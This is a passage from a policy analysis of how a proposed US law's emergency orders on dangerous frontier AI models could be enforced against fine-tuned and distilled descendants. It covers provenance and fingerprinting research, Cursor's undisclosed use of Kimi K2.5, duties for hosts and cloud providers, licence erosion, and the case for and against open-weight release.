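The software company's product may be as dangerous as the original, but the company could probably keep selling it. Commerce could serve a separate order on the company only if it were itself a frontier developer, and fine-tuning someone else's model probably wouldn't make it one.

To collect a fine, the Attorney General would have to show that the order bound the defendant, that the defendant's model descended from the named one, and that the defendant did something the order prohibited. In a civil case, the government normally has to show that each is more likely than not. A criminal conviction would require proving all three beyond reasonable doubt, and also that the violation was wilful, to the same standard.

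The phrase "in substantial part" would be especially hard to apply because the bill does not specify whether to measure how much of the training text came from another model or how much that text affected the new model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of training their models on its Claude model's answers, according to vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*. It alleged that the three had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that Moonshot had sent 3.4 million requests. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens and the training set contained 15 trillion (both figures are illustrative), Moonshot would have collected 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of the training set. But those answers could account for most of a model's ability to write good code.

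### Comparing weights and outputs

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a descendant stays recognisably close to its parent. *AttnDiff* (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with six models that developers had built from it. It measured the similarity of their weights and, separately, of the scores they give to possible next words, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

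| Model | Further training, in tokens | Similarity of weights | Similarity of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 | 0.703 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.530 | 0.783 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 | 0.637 |

Both comparisons work well after the amount of training that most customers would do, but much less well after hundreds of billions of tokens. The scores are not error rates, so an investigator can conclude little from a score of 0.5 without knowing how unrelated models score and how often one of them would score that high by chance.

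Other ways of comparing weights may withstand more modification. *SELF* (2025) derives a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights, and reports that Llama 2 still looked close to the original after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's inventors. The method also requires the suspected copy's weights, which a company selling hosted access will not normally hand over before a lawsuit.

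An investigator without the weights can send the same prompts to the original model and a suspected descendant and count how often their answers agree. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) inferred descent when agreement was significantly higher than among unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test was correct in 90–95% of the cases where it reported descent, and it found 80–90% of the true descendants. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for frontier models.

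The share of flagged models that are actually descendants also depends on how many of the screened models are descendants. Suppose a hosting site screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the one named in an order. A test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 5% of other models (an illustrative rate) would flag 85 descendants and 495 unrelated models. Such a test is good enough for choosing which models to investigate, but a court should want the weights compared before it fines anyone.

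### Planted fingerprints and declared parents

A developer can also make a model's copies and descendants easier to identify by training it, before release, to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model later gives the same answer, it probably derives from the developer's model. Whether this fingerprint survives further training depends heavily on the method used to add it. *EverTracer* (2025) tested earlier methods by fine-tuning the marked models on ordinary datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One method's detection rate fell to almost zero, and another's fell to zero in some cases.

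*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) had much better results with its own method. Nearly all fingerprints survived fine-tuning in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and slightly fewer did in a model with half a billion. But the paper tested only ten marked copies of each model. Even if all ten kept their fingerprints, the true rate of loss could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested durability under ordinary use, not against a host who wants to hide a model's origin.

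The easiest evidence of a model's origins to get is its publisher's own statement. Hosting sites let publishers list a model's parent and training data, but many leave the fields empty. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026). Nothing technical keeps a declaration attached to the model, so the next person to upload an altered copy can omit it.

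These methods work best on models that inherited weights. A model trained only on another model's answers has none of that model's weights, so comparing the two sets of weights can't prove the connection. Similar answers are weaker evidence than matching weights, because two developers may have trained on the same public text. The best evidence of copying from outputs may be the original developer's records of who requested those outputs.

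### Cursor's undisclosed parent model

In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model it presented as its own. Within hours, a developer inspecting the service's responses found an internal name beginning "kimi-k2p5", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by Moonshot, and Cursor's co-founder called the failure to disclose this "a miss".

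vc.ru reports that a Moonshot researcher also found that the two models had identical tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens. That was useful corroboration, but would have been weak proof by itself because any developer can reuse a published tokenizer. The label that gave Composer 2 away was an accident, and a regulator can't rely on a company to leave one.

About a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to a Cursor executive cited in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as the base model had, or about nine times the EU's one-third threshold. It built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi model.

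The FRONTIER Act's derived-model clause makes no exception for heavy retraining. If Kimi K2.5 had been a frontier model and Commerce had served an order on Moonshot, the order would have covered Composer 2. It might also have bound Cursor, because Moonshot confirmed an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers. The government would have a weaker case against a company that had downloaded the weights without arranging a licence, because that company would have no such tie to Moonshot.

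### Hosts, cloud providers and business users

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that "developers lose control" once they publish weights, but that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Sites where people download models are one possible chokepoint. A site could require publishers to declare a model's parent, check the declaration with software, and remove a model named in an order. This would slow the spread of new copies but wouldn't affect copies people already have.

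Companies that run models for others have more control. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that anyone may host open weights, so Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can all offer them to customers. A host can run filters, check who its customers are and stop serving a dangerous model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which favours a mix of open and proprietary models, argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act.

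Such duties would affect a large share of the people using the biggest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, so just holding them requires about 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that much hardware, but many companies and governments do, and small models run on a laptop.

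The US government has already started to regulate who may rent computing power. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through overseas data centres. The rule covers access to chips and does not require cloud providers to find out which models their customers are running. A duty aimed at dangerous models would have to require this too, which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

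Policymakers in Washington have also discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. A narrower rule would address much of their concern. Congress could extend emergency orders to commercial hosts, but bind them only once Commerce has notified them which model to stop serving, so they would not have to guess which models were dangerous.

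Business users are harder to find. In August, 60% of the American token requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that companies that run a model on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's billing records. He was describing a congressional report on how Cursor's maker, Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. DoorDash told investigators that it checks model files against digital fingerprints, so at least some businesses could tell a regulator which version they run.

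Government contracts offer a practical way to get that information from others. The committees behind the report want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. To enforce a ban, agencies would have to ask contractors where their models came from. The Trump administration is considering a wider requirement for American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*. Both proposals target Chinese models, but the same disclosures would help trace the descendants of a dangerous American model.

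### What happens to licence terms

A developer can attach conditions to its weights, such as a ban on certain uses or a duty to pass the same conditions on. Evidence suggests that these conditions often disappear. Jewitt, Li and colleagues audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms.

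Even large companies neglect simple licensing formalities. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and other items that 15 well-known organisations had published under permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. These omissions make it harder for a later user to know which terms apply, though they are not dangerous in themselves.

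Software could find many of these problems. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, and *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display upstream licences automatically. The same paper warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement", but both audits measured compliance and provide little evidence of how often developers enforce their terms.

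The Cursor case is no clearer. According to vc.ru, the Kimi licence restricts free commercial use by services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor reportedly earns over $2 billion a year, more than eight times the revenue limit. The Moonshot researcher complained in a since-deleted post that Cursor had neither followed the licence nor paid. Moonshot then said through its official account that the use was authorised. There is no public evidence that anyone enforced the licence.

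### The decision before release

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give foreigners access to two of its hosted models. Khawam reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of the month. The shutdown was a crude measure, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could reverse it.

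Nobody can recall a copy that someone has downloaded to private hardware in another country. An American order has no force there, and the owner can keep the machine offline. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that open-weight models "cannot be recalled" after release. The most important decision is therefore whether to release the weights, because until then the developer can still run the worst-case tests and withhold the weights if the model fails.

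The FRONTIER Act gives the government little say in that decision. The developer can publish its transparency report on the same day as the weights, and Commerce could block the release only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A Senate draft would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

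A power to block publication would probably face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The power would also have little effect on foreign developers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The US could restrict American hosts, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

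### The case for open release

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can study them and that many people could not otherwise afford advanced AI. According to a Just Security article, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and they would probably use Chinese models if American releases stopped. Another article there argues that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their customers, while doing little about domestic misuse.

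The argument about outside scrutiny is strong, because much of the evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals comes from researchers who could download models and tamper with them. But finding a flaw does not repair the copies already in use. Developers could give researchers controlled access to the weights before release, which would provide some of the scrutiny without the permanent risk, although fewer people would take part.

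Supporters also say regulators should measure the risk a release adds to what is already available. This is the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally dangerous one. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index of AI ability. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, a developer of a weaker model could argue its release adds almost no risk.

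A general index cannot settle that, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens. The comparison should test both models for dangerous abilities after harmful fine-tuning. It also needs a fixed baseline, as a change-control plan does. An August article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but supports requiring their developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to release open models regularly, would require each one to pass an independent risk evaluation first.

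The added-risk argument is weakest for the first open model to give novices substantial help with a weapon, because attackers would not already have a comparable model. Once it was released, developers of later models could cite it as part of the baseline. A developer that wrongly delayed such a model could still publish it months later, but could not take it back after publishing.
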